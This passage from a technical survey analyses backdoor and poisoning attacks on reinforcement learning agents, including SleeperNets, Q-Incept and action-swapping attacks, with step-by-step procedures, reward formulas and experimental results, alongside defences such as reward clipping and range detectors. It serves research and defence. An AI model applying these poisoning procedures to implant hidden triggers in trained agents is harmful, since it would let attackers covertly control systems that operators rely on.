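Lu and colleagues also used the messages to create a backdoor. They optimized one function to produce the messages during training and another to produce them afterwards, judging both by how well the attacker could control the trained agent. In Reacher, the agent learned to move the arm to a blue circle, and the attacker then tried to make it reach a yellow circle at a random location. The attacker had one attempt at each new agent and could not practice on it first. Under the attacker's control, the agent did nearly as well as one trained directly to pursue the attacker's goal.

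To check whether the training messages were responsible, the researchers trained other agents with messages from a random function. In Reacher, even an attacker who could practise on the finished agent could not fully control it, so the optimized training messages had evidently made the original agent easier to steer. In Pendulum, the optimized messages also made ten separately trained agents respond to later messages in much the same way.

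All of this is consistent with the proofs. During training, the agent sees each state with only one message, f(s). The attacker later pairs the same state with other messages, and an agent that follows the best policy for the training task could respond to these new pairs in any way.

The result is also quite different from a backdoor with a fixed trigger and target action:

| | Fixed trigger | Adversarial Cheap Talk |
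|---|---|---|
| During training | Appears on a small share of steps | A message on every step |
| After training | The same pattern each time | A new message for each state and goal |
| Attacker's aim | One action, a+ | Any goal they can score, such as reaching a point |
| Access after training | Can display the pattern | Must read the state and write a message at every step |

The attacker gains finer control but has to stay connected to the deployed agent, so a printed sticker would not be enough. The score used to optimize the backdoor does not measure how well the agent does its original job, so the method does not directly optimize for stealth. Because the attack has no single target action, success at steering the arm cannot be converted into an ASR for a+.

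### Near misses in 2025 and 2026

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have implanted a fixed trigger and target action in an online agent through observations alone. Some papers describe attacks that sound similar but rely on further access. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), the attacker supplies the policy, and the victim trusts it. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) poisons only the prompts used to train a language model, but those prompts also make harmful answers earn higher rewards than refusals.

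In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimize when the trigger first appears, which input it changes and what value it takes. They list inserting triggers among the attacker's abilities, but not changing rewards. However, when describing the attack, they write that the attacker also "manipulates learning signals" to link the trigger to the target action. The success rates of up to 99.9% therefore cannot be attributed to access to observations alone.

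The attack on a TurtleBot3 robot in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* has a similar gap. Its stated attacker cannot modify the reward function, but after each ordinary PPO update, the published algorithm performs another update on the triggered images, using a loss that measures how far the robot's command is from the attacker's target. An attacker who can only alter camera images cannot add this term to the victim's loss function, and being able to add it would make changing the rewards unnecessary. The agent trained this way had an ASR of 83.5% on the real robot.

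## Access to rewards, during an episode or after it

An attacker who writes only to observations usually leaves every action with the value it had before. Write access to rewards removes this limit, because the attacker can pay the agent differently in δ(s) than in s. If the attacker changes the reward in the triggered state and nothing later, the Bellman equation gives

Q′(δ(s), a) = R′(δ(s), a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

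The second term is the same as in the ordinary state s. The target action is therefore the best choice only if, for every other action a,

reward for a+ − reward for a > γ × (value after a − value after a+)

The left side is the reward gap the attacker creates, and the right side is the future loss, which is the later reward the agent gives up by taking a+. In the two-path example, the future loss is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99. Attackers with write access to rewards can differ in how large a gap they may create and in whether they can find out how large it must be.

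### Fixed rewards

TrojDRL and BadRL set the reward in triggered states to a fixed value, +c for the target action and −c for any other, which makes the reward gap 2c. In the two-path example, the attack succeeds only if c exceeds 4.5 when γ = 0.9 and 49.5 when γ = 0.99. TrojDRL's original rewards of +1 and −1 would fail in both cases.

These thresholds assume that the trigger appears only in Start. If it can also appear in Prosper, where both actions let the agent stay, the agent can collect +c there by taking a+. With γ = 0.99 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, c must then exceed about 65. At a rate of 2.5%, no value of c is large enough, because each increase in c adds more to the bonuses the agent expects in Prosper than to the reward gap in Start.

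In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed c works for every task. Choose any c, and consider a task in which a+ ends the episode while the alternative leads to a state called Survive, which pays c on every step. In the triggered copy of the starting state, a+ is worth c. The alternative costs c at once but then earns c on every later step, for a total of −c + cγ/(1 − γ). This is more than c whenever γ is above 2/3. (The published proof puts the threshold at 1/2 because it does not discount the first reward in Survive. The conclusion is the same.)

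A second task in the same proof shows how fixed rewards can damage the agent's ordinary behaviour. The agent can reach a finish line by a fast path or by a slow one that passes through an extra state. Each state on the way contains the trigger with probability β, and an agent that has learned the backdoor receives +c in triggered states, so the slow path gives it one more chance at that reward. If the reward for finishing is also c, the slow path is better when γ exceeds 1 − β. With a poisoning rate of 5%, this happens at any γ above 0.95.

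In experiments by Rathbun and colleagues, the right value of c varied widely between tasks. For each task, they looked for the range in which TrojDRL and BadRL had some success without seriously harming the agent's ordinary score. That range was 0.05 to 0.1 for a Bitcoin trading task and 30 to 40 for Highway Merge.

*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by testing fixed rewards on 38 combinations of task, trigger and target action. No single value worked on all of them. In a later comparison, rewards of ±1 produced an ASR of 99.5% in Hopper, a one-legged robot task, but cut the agent's normalised ordinary score to 44%. In a multi-agent chase game, the same rewards left the ordinary score intact but produced an ASR of only 2.8%.

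UNIDOOR searches for c while the victim trains. The attacker waits for the agent to make some progress on its real task, then raises c when the ASR lags behind a schedule and lowers it when the ordinary score does. Averaged over 13 combinations of task and algorithm, this gave an ASR of 85%, compared with 58% for rewards of ±1, and the ordinary score was also slightly better. The attacker needs read access to the rewards and to the agent's responses to the trigger, and write access to the replay buffer. At any given moment, c is the same in every state, so UNIDOOR adapts to the task but not to the future loss in a particular state.

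### Inner-loop and outer-loop access

The SleeperNets paper introduced the distinction between inner-loop access, tampering step by step during an episode, and outer-loop access, editing the record after the episode ends. For an attacker who changes rewards, the main difference is that an inner-loop attacker must choose the reward r_t before knowing how the episode will turn out, while an outer-loop attacker can change r_t after seeing all the rewards that followed.

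The timing also affects whether the agent sees the trigger before it acts. In an inner-loop attack it does, so once the backdoor begins to work, the agent takes a+ on triggered steps during training, with real consequences such as a crash. In an outer-loop attack on stored records, the agent acts on the ordinary observation and the attacker adds the trigger afterwards. The backdoor is never activated during training, which should help keep the training scores normal. However, like TrojDRL's weak attacker, an attacker who edits only observations and rewards then depends on the agent to try a+ by itself, in this case in ordinary states.

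The two kinds of access may also differ in how deeply the attacker must penetrate the victim's system, but Rathbun and colleagues' papers disagree on this. The first version of the SleeperNets paper treats them as equally demanding, while the Daze paper associates outer-loop attacks with malware that can reach the training machine's memory.

### How SleeperNets sets the rewards

SleeperNets uses outer-loop access to create a reward gap that fits each state. It works as follows:

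1. The agent plays a full episode without interference.
2. The attacker selects a share β of the recorded steps at random.
3. For each selected step t, the attacker adds up the discounted rewards that followed. This gives estimates of V(s_t) and V(s_{t+1}).
4. The attacker inserts the trigger into the stored observation s_t.
5. The attacker replaces r_t with +c if the recorded action was a+ and −c if it was not, and then subtracts αγV(s_{t+1}). The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the future to cancel.
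6. The attacker adjusts the preceding reward, r_{t−1}, so that the trigger does not change the value of the state before it.
7. The victim's algorithm learns from the edited episode as usual.

The proofs use a simpler version of step 5, in which α = 1 and the first part of the reward is 1 for a+ and 0 for any other action. The value of an action in a triggered state is then

(1 or 0) − γV(s′) + γV(s′) = 1 or 0

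The future cancels out, and only the attacker's reward remains. For the two-path example with γ = 0.9, this gives:

| Action in δ(Start) | Reward the attacker writes | Discounted future | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −9 | 9 | 0 |
| a+ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With γ = 0.99, the attacker would write a reward of −99 for a, and the final values would still be 0 and 1. The attacker does not have to guess a suitable c, because the recorded episode already contains the future loss.

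Step 6 protects the agent's ordinary behaviour. Suppose a state called Entrance leads to Start with no reward. Entrance is normally worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the trigger appears in Start and the agent takes a+ there, the value of Start drops from 9 to 1, and Entrance would be worth 0.9. The attacker changes the reward for leaving Entrance from 0 to 7.2, which restores its value to 8.1. Without this correction, an agent might learn to avoid or seek out states that often come before the trigger, as it does on the slow path.

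At this step, the printed pseudocode subtracts the discounted reward that the attacker has just written, whereas the formula in the proofs subtracts the discounted value of the triggered state. If the agent took action a in Start, the pseudocode would give the step out of Entrance a reward of 16.2 instead of 8.1, and Entrance would look twice as valuable as it is. The error would affect few records at low poisoning rates, but the proofs cover only the formula.

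Rathbun and colleagues prove that, with the formula, any policy's value in a triggered state equals the probability that it takes a+ there, and its value in every ordinary state is the same as in the untampered task. Unlike any fixed c, the formula therefore guarantees that a policy is optimal in the altered task only if it always takes a+ in triggered states and is optimal for the victim's task everywhere else.

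The guarantee requires the attacker to know the value of each state under the agent's current policy, which changes as the agent learns. SleeperNets estimates these values from the returns of each new episode. This suits PPO better than DQN, which may reuse a record long after the agent's policy has improved. By then, the amount the attacker subtracted no longer matches the future rewards the agent expects. The six-task comparison below used only PPO.

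An inner-loop attacker could partly imitate SleeperNets. The simulator often returns the reward for the previous action together with the new state, so an attacker who decides to add the trigger to that state can still adjust that reward. However, they would have to predict the future loss with a value estimate learned from earlier episodes, whereas an outer-loop attacker can see the actual outcome.

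### Results on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with TrojDRL's weak attack (TrojDRL-W) and the version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger (BadRL-M). They trained PPO agents on six tasks, three times per setting, at poisoning rates of 0.005% for Bitcoin trading, 0.03% for the two Atari games and 0.5% for the other three. They tried two values of c for each attack and reported the better result. The second figure in each cell is the benign return as a percentage of a clean agent's, capped at 100%.

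| Task | SleeperNets: ASR / return | TrojDRL-W: ASR / return | BadRL-M: ASR / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
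| Qbert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |

In Highway Merge, the agent is supposed to move left to make room for a vehicle joining the motorway, and the target action was to merge right. Merging right at the wrong moment can easily cause a collision, so the future loss is often large. In the Bitcoin task, the target action was to bet everything on a fall in the price, but the agent could reverse the bet the next day, and TrojDRL-W reached 97.5%.

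BadRL-M failed in Highway Merge for a separate reason. It poisons only the states where a+ does the most harm, and this task has very few of them, so the attack rarely inserted the trigger. Its ASR of 0.2% mainly reflects that choice of steps and is weak evidence about inner-loop access. TrojDRL-W, which chooses steps without regard to harm, is the better comparison, although its ASR varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points in Highway Merge and 47 in Car Racing.

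All three attacks also stopped poisoning whenever the current ASR reached 100%. In Breakout, this let SleeperNets finish with an overall poisoning rate of 0.001%. An inner-loop attacker can estimate the ASR by watching what the agent does on triggered steps. In SleeperNets, the agent never acts on a triggered observation during training, so the attacker must query the policy separately, which requires another kind of read access.

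### How much came from the timing

SleeperNets differs from TrojDRL-W in when the attacker writes and in how the attacker sets the reward. To separate the two, Rathbun and colleagues set α = 0, so that SleeperNets no longer cancelled the future and wrote only +c or −c in triggered states. The results in Highway Merge at a poisoning rate of 0.5% were:

| c | SleeperNets with α = 0 | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
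|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 11.4% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 30.6% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 100% | 56.7% | 0.1% |

With c = 40, SleeperNets reached 95.1% at a poisoning rate of only 0.25%. TrojDRL-W needed a rate of 2.5% to reach 92.1%, and the agent's ordinary return fell by 11%. (The published table of these figures appears to have the TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M rows swapped, since it contradicts both the text and the results above.)

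The researchers credit the improvement to outer-loop access and describe the reward changes as equal in size across the three attacks. The changes are equal only at the triggered step. Even with α = 0, SleeperNets also changes the preceding reward, often by close to c, while the other two attacks do not. The test therefore shows that the outer-loop attack can succeed in Highway Merge without cancelling future returns, but not that timing alone explains the improvement.

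In Car Racing, cancelling future rewards was essential to SleeperNets. With c = 10, its attack success rate (ASR) was 22% at α = 0, 74% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 1. At α = 0, with no cancellation, it did worse than TrojDRL-W, which had an ASR of 73% but also ruined the agent's driving.

### Limits on the size of the rewards

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker can write any number as the reward. As γ approaches 1, the reward that SleeperNets writes for a in the two-path example falls towards minus infinity. Rathbun and colleagues name this unlimited growth in magnitude as the attack's main limitation. An attacker who must stay within the reward bounds has less access than one who can exceed them, even if both can write to the same signal.

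If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the strongest change an attacker can make in δ(Start) is to set the reward to 1 for a+ and 0 for a. Fixed and adaptive rules then give the same result. The target action is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 9, so the attack fails, as it does at every γ above 1/2. More generally, an attacker who can change only the reward in the triggered state can succeed only if the future loss is smaller than the distance between the bounds.

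A victim can impose such limits without suspecting an attack. Many training programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a chosen interval with the nearest endpoint. Clipping to the interval from 0 to 1 turns SleeperNets' −9 into 0, and a is again worth 9. Other programs normalise rewards, rescaling them to a standard size. Dividing every reward by the same number would not stop the attack, because it shrinks the task's and the attacker's rewards equally. Mapping the observed range onto the interval from 0 to 1 would stop it in this example, because −9 becomes 0 and the rewards in Prosper remain 1, which makes a worth 9 and a+ worth 1.

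If the victim clips rewards before storing them, however, an outer-loop attacker who edits the stored values avoids the limit.

A simple check can catch out-of-range rewards in storage too. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues describe a detector that flags any reward outside the range that the untampered task can give. It never flags a legitimate reward, as long as the victim knows the true range. In Qbert, where rewards ran from 0 to 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5. The detector would miss a reward of 1 for a useless move, because 1 is a permitted value. To catch that, the victim would have to work out what the reward should have been.

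To stay within the bounds, an attacker does not need to know them in advance. In the Q-Incept experiments, every attack used the smallest and largest rewards it had recorded so far. Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets under this restriction at two poisoning rates per task:

| Task | Target action | ASR at the higher rate | ASR at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Stand still | 100% (at 0.1%) | 100% (at 0.05%) |
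| Safety Car | Accelerate | 87.0% (at 0.1%) | 84.0% (at 0.05%) |
| Qbert | Move right | 55.6% (at 0.3%) | 20.0% (at 0.1%) |
| Pacman | Stand still | 11.3% (at 0.3%) | 42.7% (at 0.1%) |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 1.5% (at 10%) | 1.5% (at 7.5%) |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 0.1% (at 1%) | 0.0% (at 0.5%) |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.0% (at 0.3%) | 45.9% (at 0.1%) |

The pattern broadly fits the rule about future loss. Standing still is usually harmless in Breakout, and the car in Safety Car accelerates weakly, but one wrong move in Frogger can end the game. In Highway Merge, the attacker also cannot penalize the agent, because all the rewards are positive.

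In Frogger and Pacman, more poisoning lowered the ASR, possibly because when a+ remains the worse choice in triggered states, each extra triggered record gives the agent more practice at avoiding it. The Pacman results varied too much between training runs to show much, but the Frogger results were more consistent.

In Highway Merge, SleeperNets achieved an ASR of 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% without reward bounds, but only 1.5% at a poisoning rate of 10% with them. These figures come from two papers, so other differences in the experiments may have contributed, but twenty times as much poisoning did not make up for the smaller rewards. The Q-Incept paper also compares results with and without the bounds in Qbert at a single poisoning rate, and both SleeperNets and TrojDRL were much less successful with them. Rathbun and colleagues developed Q-Incept, which also rewrites stored actions,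 to address this problem.

### Small changes spread over many steps

The argument that a bounded attack must fail on the two paths also depends on which rewards the attacker may change. Rathbun and colleagues assume that rewards for moves between ordinary states stay as they were. Without that assumption, an outer-loop attacker could find an episode in which the agent took action a in Start, insert the trigger there, and set every later reward in the record to 0. Each value would be within the bounds. PPO adds up recorded rewards, so if the record is long enough, it would give action a almost no credit and favor a+, which has a reward of 1. The attack would not work on DQN, which takes the value of Prosper from its own estimate, because most of the records behind that estimate would be unchanged. The attack would also leave a long run of zeros where the victim should see ones.

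Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, deliberately spread their changes over many states. Their attacker edits only the rewards in the replay buffer and never inserts a trigger during training. The trigger is a condition that a normal agent rarely meets, such as leaning back by more than 34 degrees in Walker2D, a two-legged robot task. After training, the attacker sets off the backdoor by altering the angle the robot observes.

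The method looks for the smallest reward changes, measured by the sum of their squares, that make the attacker's chosen policy better than every alternative by a margin ε. Since an action's value depends on later rewards, many small changes elsewhere can replace one large change in the triggered state. In CartPole, Zhang and colleagues compared this with a simpler attack that gives the target action the maximum reward and every other action the minimum. Both attacks worked, but the changes in triggered states measured 1.64 with their method and 5.00 with the simpler one. Over all states, the figures were closer, at 1.58 and 1.99.

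| Task | Margin ε | Fall in return without the trigger | Fall in return with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.5 | 2.2% | 82.3% |
| Walker2D | 0.25 | 4.6% | 71.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report the loss of return, not ASR, so these figures do not show how often the agent took the intended action. In practice, the attacker needs to be able to run the task or something close to it, although they state that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the task. This is because the chosen policy copies a normal agent's behaviour in all untriggered states, and the attacker obtains that behaviour by first training a normal agent.

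An attacker without write access to observations during training must use a state that the task already contains as the trigger, so the agent will also misbehave whenever it reaches that state on its own. The two-path example has no rare state that could serve as the trigger. Without a separate δ(Start), any reward change that makes a+ the better choice in Start does so whether or not the attacker is present.

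*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents SpecDRL, an outer-loop attack that also tries to make the reward changes less conspicuous. The attacker selects the most influential steps based on the rewards that followed and how far they differed from the agent's predictions. The attacker then chooses rewards that keep the agent's value estimates nearly consistent with one another and limit the change in the total return. The attack succeeded almost every time on 12 Atari games. However, limiting the change in total return does not keep individual rewards within the reward bounds. A large bonus and a large penalty can both trip the range detector even if they cancel out over the episode.

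## Access to actions, before execution or in stored data

When rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes only the rewards in δ(Start) can make a+ worth 1, while a is still worth 9. Write access to actions can close this gap, but only if the attacker uses it in certain ways. Papers on backdoors use "action manipulation" for several kinds of tampering, which differ in whether the training record still matches what happened in the simulator.

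### Forced, swapped and rewritten actions

Each training step involves three copies of the action: the one the policy chose, the one the simulator executed and the one the program stored. Normally all three are the same. The table shows three ways an attacker can create a record of a+ in a triggered state.

| Tampering | Chosen | Executed | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced action | a | a+ | a+ |
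| Swapped action | a+ | a | a+ |
| Rewritten action | a | a | a+ |

The strong attacker of Kiourti and colleagues uses forced actions, so the record is true: a+ really did produce the stored outcome.

Swapping and rewriting actions both create an action mismatch, in which the record pairs a+ with the outcome of a. The resulting records are identical, so a learning algorithm cannot tell which method the attacker used. However, an attacker who swaps actions has to wait for the agent to choose a+, while one who rewrites them can use any step.

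Swapping and forcing actions also require access to different places. An attacker can swap actions with a wrapper around the simulator, because the training program usually stores the action it sent, even if the wrapper passes on a different one. To force an action, the attacker must change it inside the training program before it is stored. TrojDRL's strong attacker may therefore need deeper access to the victim's system than an attacker who swaps actions.

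In each row of the table, one copy of the action disagrees with the other two. A victim could detect any of these attacks by logging all three copies separately and comparing them, but can't make this comparison with only the stored records. PPO allows another check because it needs the probability that the old policy gave to each stored action, and many programs save this number during play. If an attacker rewrites the action but not its saved probability, the two will no longer match.

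### Why forced actions do not change values

In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues describe forcing as a change to the agent's policy in triggered states:

probability of action x = ρ × (1 if x is a+, otherwise 0) + (1 − ρ) × π(x | δ(s))

Here ρ is the probability that the attacker intervenes. The formula changes how often the agent takes a+, but not what happens afterwards. In the two-path example, a+ still ends the episode and a still leads to Prosper. With bounded rewards and γ = 0.9, the values therefore stay at 1 for a+ and 9 for a.

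Forcing a+ can even work against the attacker. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the attacker forces a+ on half of the triggered steps, while the agent chooses a on the rest. The average return from δ(Start) is 5, so a+ has an advantage of −4 and a has one of 4. Each forced example gives the agent more evidence that a+ is the worse action. Forcing helps only when the rewards already make a+ the better action and the agent hasn't tried it often enough to learn this.

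Research on safety interventions supports the same distinction. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what an agent learns when its actions are overridden, for example by a human supervisor. The paper proves that Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, converges to the action values of the task without overrides if the program stores the executed actions. This holds whatever rule is used to override actions, as long as the agent keeps experiencing every action in every state. The proof applies to agents that keep their values in a table.

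If the program stores the chosen action instead, the override appears to be part of the environment's behavior. Langlois and Everitt illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent earns a small reward for drinking whisky, but many of its later moves are random. The Q-learning agent learned to drink because its records contained the random moves that the simulator had executed. It would have learned to avoid the whisky if the records had contained the moves it had chosen.

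Forced actions can still affect the values of states that come before the trigger. Langlois and Everitt found that one version of Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, accounted for later overrides. PPO also adds up the rewards that follow a forced action. In the earlier example, a state called Entrance leads to Start and has a value of 8.1. If the trigger appears in Start on 0.5% of visits and the attacker forces a+ on half of those, the value of Entrance falls to about 8.08. At such a low poisoning rate, this should do little harm to the agent's ordinary behaviour.

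### Swapped actions

Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who sits between the agent and the environment. This attacker sees the states, actions and rewards, and can replace an action before the environment receives it. The agent then attributes the result to the action it sent. In a self-driving car, for example, an attacker could interfere with the signal that controls the braking force.

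Liu and Lai's attacker wants the agent to follow a chosen policy in every state. The attack has no trigger and replaces the agent's whole policy, so it is not a backdoor attack. A backdoor attacker could, however, use the same kind of tampering only in triggered states.

The simplest version is the exchange attack. When the agent picks either the target action or the best action, the attacker executes the other. In δ(Start), without any change to the rewards, choosing the target action a+ would lead to Prosper and be worth 9, while choosing a would end the episode and be worth 0.

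Liu and Lai see two drawbacks in this attack. Once the agent has learned the target policy, the attacker must keep swapping the agent's actions at nearly every step, and the agent's rewards during training do not fall. Neither matters much to a backdoor attacker, because the poisoning rate already limits how many steps the attacker tampers with, and normal rewards during training help hide the attack. After training, the attacker stops swapping actions, and a+ has its real effect.

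The exchange attack requires the attacker to know the best action in each state. Liu and Lai's other attacks change nothing when the agent picks the target action, which greatly reduces the number of swaps. If the agent picks any other action, the attacker sometimes executes the target action and sometimes the worst available action. This makes the target policy look best, but only if some action is worse than the target action. In the two-path example, the target action a+ is already the worst, so the attacker could at most replace a with a+, which would make both choices worth 0.

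In a version called LCB-H, the attacker starts with no knowledge of the task and estimates which action is worst while the agent trains. When the agent chooses a non-target action in an episode of H steps, the attacker replaces it with the suspected worst action with probability 1/H, and with the target action otherwise. The attacker uses the target action more often because it needs to see that action's results to estimate the values of the other actions.

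Liu and Lai tested LCB-H on three learning algorithms in a ring-shaped world with ten states and five actions. Across a billion ten-step episodes, the number of swaps grew only logarithmically with the number of steps. All three algorithms stored their values in tables, and the proofs cover only this case, so the work does not show how well the attack would perform against a neural network.

### Swapped actions with bounded rewards

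*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares attackers who can change rewards, swap actions or do both. These attackers want to replace the agent's whole policy, so the results are not about backdoors. The paper proves that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes only rewards or only actions cannot always succeed, but one who changes both can.

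The proof uses a task with two states. Each episode lasts two steps, later rewards count in full, and the attacker wants the agent to always stay in its current state.

| Room | Reward for staying (target) | Reward for switching rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Room 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

An agent that starts in Room 1 and stays there earns 0.5. An attacker who changes rewards can make the switch to Room 2 earn 0, but the agent still earns 0.6 for staying in Room 2 afterward, so switching first is better.

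An attacker who swaps actions can turn the switch into a stay, which leaves the agent in Room 1 with a total of 0.5. This ties with the target policy, but Rangi and colleagues require the target policy to be strictly better. An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can keep the agent in Room 1 and set the reward for the attempted switch to 0. The agent then earns only 0.25, so staying is better.

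The combined attack works in the same way on larger tasks. Whenever the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. Every choice then leads to the same next state, so the agent's choice affects only its immediate reward. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the task. Against any learning algorithm that is efficient by a standard measure, the total tampering grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

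The two negative results depend on the rule that Rangi and colleagues' attacker may tamper with a step only if the agent did not choose the target action. Without this rule, an attacker could give a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for switching in both rooms, and an agent that always stayed would receive a total of 2, the highest possible. The exchange attack would also succeed. The rule keeps the amount of tampering small because the agent eventually takes the target action almost all the time.

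The impossibility results do not carry over directly to backdoor attackers, because these attackers can tamper with a step whichever action the agent chose, but must leave ordinary states almost untouched. However, the two-path example shows that changing bounded rewards in triggered states is not always enough either. The combined attack would also need a small change to work in δ(Start), because it would give both a and a+ a value of 0. Rangi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every action has a positive average reward. A backdoor attacker could break the tie by setting the reward for a+ to 1.

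### Adversarial inception

Rangi and colleagues' attack gives the other actions the outcome of the target action. Adversarial inception, the idea behind Q-Incept, instead gives the target action, a+, the outcome of the best action. In the altered task M′, an agent that takes a+ in δ(s) moves to the next state as if it had taken the best action in s, while every other action has its usual effect. The attacker also raises the reward for a+ and lowers the reward for the alternatives, within the reward bounds.

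The following values are for the two-path example with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1.

| Tampering in δ(Start) | Value of a+ | Value of a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 |
| Rewards | 1 | 9 |
| Rewards and forced actions | 1 | 9 |
| Outcome of a given to a+, rewards unchanged | 9 | 9 |
| Outcome of a given to a+, rewards changed | 10 | 9 |
| Outcomes of a and a+ exchanged, rewards unchanged | 9 | 0 |

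Without a reward change, inception gives a+ and a the same value, 9, because both now lead to the outcome of a. The agent would have no reason to prefer a+, so the attacker still needs to adjust the rewards. In theory any positive bonus is enough, because it no longer has to outweigh the future loss. In practice a small bonus may be hard to learn from, since at γ = 0.99 the values are 100 and 99, and a network's estimates could easily be wrong by more than 1%.

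The tie occurs because a+ gets a better outcome while the outcome of a gets no worse. An attacker who can rewrite stored actions could also imitate the exchange attack by relabeling some stored a+ steps as a. This would require no reward changes, but the agent would have to try a+ occasionally. Q-Incept does not relabel steps this way. The Daze attack, by Rathbun and colleagues, breaks the tie without changing rewards by making an agent that ignores a+ act at random for a while.

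The theory sets the size of the reward change by looking at the reward r̂ from the previous step. As in SleeperNets, the attacker offsets a bonus in a triggered state by changing the reward before it. Here that means lowering r̂ by γ times the bonus, but not past the minimum reward L. The largest bonus that the attacker can cancel is therefore

(r̂ − L)/γ

The largest penalty for another action is (U − r̂)/γ, where U is the maximum reward. The attacker also limits the new reward in the triggered state to the range from L to U.

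Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about this altered task. First, a+ is the best action in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere. Second, a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of M′ exactly when it is optimal there in the original task. The second theorem is less obvious because inception helps a poor policy by giving it the results of the best action whenever it takes a+ in a triggered state. An optimal policy gains nothing from this help, so no other policy can do better than it.

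The proof of the first theorem shows only that a+ is at least as good as the alternatives, and it ignores the limits on the new reward. This matters in the two-path example if the agent reaches Start from Entrance with a reward of 0. The formula then allows no bonus for a+, and the reward for a is already at its minimum, so the result is a tie at 9. Rathbun and colleagues' calculation gives a+ a bonus of 1, which is possible if the episode begins in Start, with no previous reward to correct.

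### How Q-Incept works

The theory describes swapped actions, because the simulator would have to execute the best action when the agent chose a+. Rathbun and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot interfere with an episode while it runs. Q-Incept therefore creates the same kind of record afterwards, by rewriting stored actions:

1. The agent plays an episode without interference.
2. The attacker updates the smallest and largest rewards recorded so far, which serve as the reward bounds.
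3. The attacker uses a separate Q-network to score each recorded step. The score is the estimated value of the agent's action minus the average estimated value under the agent's policy.
4. The attacker selects a share β of the steps at random, favouring those whose scores are far from zero in either direction.
5. The attacker inserts the trigger into the stored observation for each selected step.
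6. If the score is positive, the attacker replaces the stored action with a+.
7. The attacker sets the reward to the maximum if the stored action is now a+ and to the minimum otherwise.
8. The attacker adjusts the previous reward to compensate, without leaving the bounds.
9. The victim's algorithm learns from the edited records, and the attacker continues to train the Q-network on the agent's ordinary experience.

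Suppose the agent took a in Start and moved to Prosper. After the attacker rewrites the action, the record shows the agent taking a+ in δ(Start), receiving a reward of 1 and moving to Prosper. A DQN agent would compute a target of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for a+. The agent never has to try a+, which is an important advantage of this attack over SleeperNets.

The attacker also uses steps with very low scores. If the agent took an action other than a+ in one of these steps, the attacker keeps the action and adds the trigger. The agent then learns to associate taking other actions when the trigger is present with bad results.

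Step 7 always uses the largest possible reward change, even if step 8 cannot fully cancel its effect on the previous state. In the Entrance example, the attacker would need to lower the previous reward from 0 to −0.9 to cancel it, which is out of bounds. Entrance would therefore appear to be worth 9 instead of 8.1 on triggered visits, but at a poisoning rate of 0.5% this would raise its average value by less than 0.005. Rathbun and colleagues report that this version achieved a higher ASR than the exact formula, with a similar benign return.

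The scoring rule is a looser approximation of the theory. The theory compares the actions available in a single state, but the published formula appears to compare each step with an average over all the states the policy visits. In the two-path example, a trained agent spends nearly all its time in Prosper, where each step is worth 10. Taking a in Start is worth 9, so it would get a negative score and Q-Incept would not rewrite it. The values of 10 and 9 therefore show what inception can achieve, but this version of Q-Incept might not achieve it on this task.

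Q-Incept needs read access to rewards to train its Q-network, and the network takes time to become useful. In the experiments, the attacker did not start poisoning until 4% to 10% of the way through training. The additional computation also slows training, which could reveal the attack. On Rathbun and colleagues' desktop, training on Qbert ran at 730 steps per second with Q-Incept, compared with 1,038 with SleeperNets and 987 with TrojDRL.

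### Results on seven tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested the three attacks on PPO agents and kept all of them within the reward bounds. TrojDRL used forced actions. The trigger was a 6×6-pixel checkerboard in the corner of the image, except in Safety Car and CAGE-2, where it was an extra yes-or-no value in the observation. The table gives the average ASR over five training runs at the higher of two poisoning rates. The last column gives Q-Incept's results at the lower rate.

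| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Q-Incept at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% (at 0.05%) |
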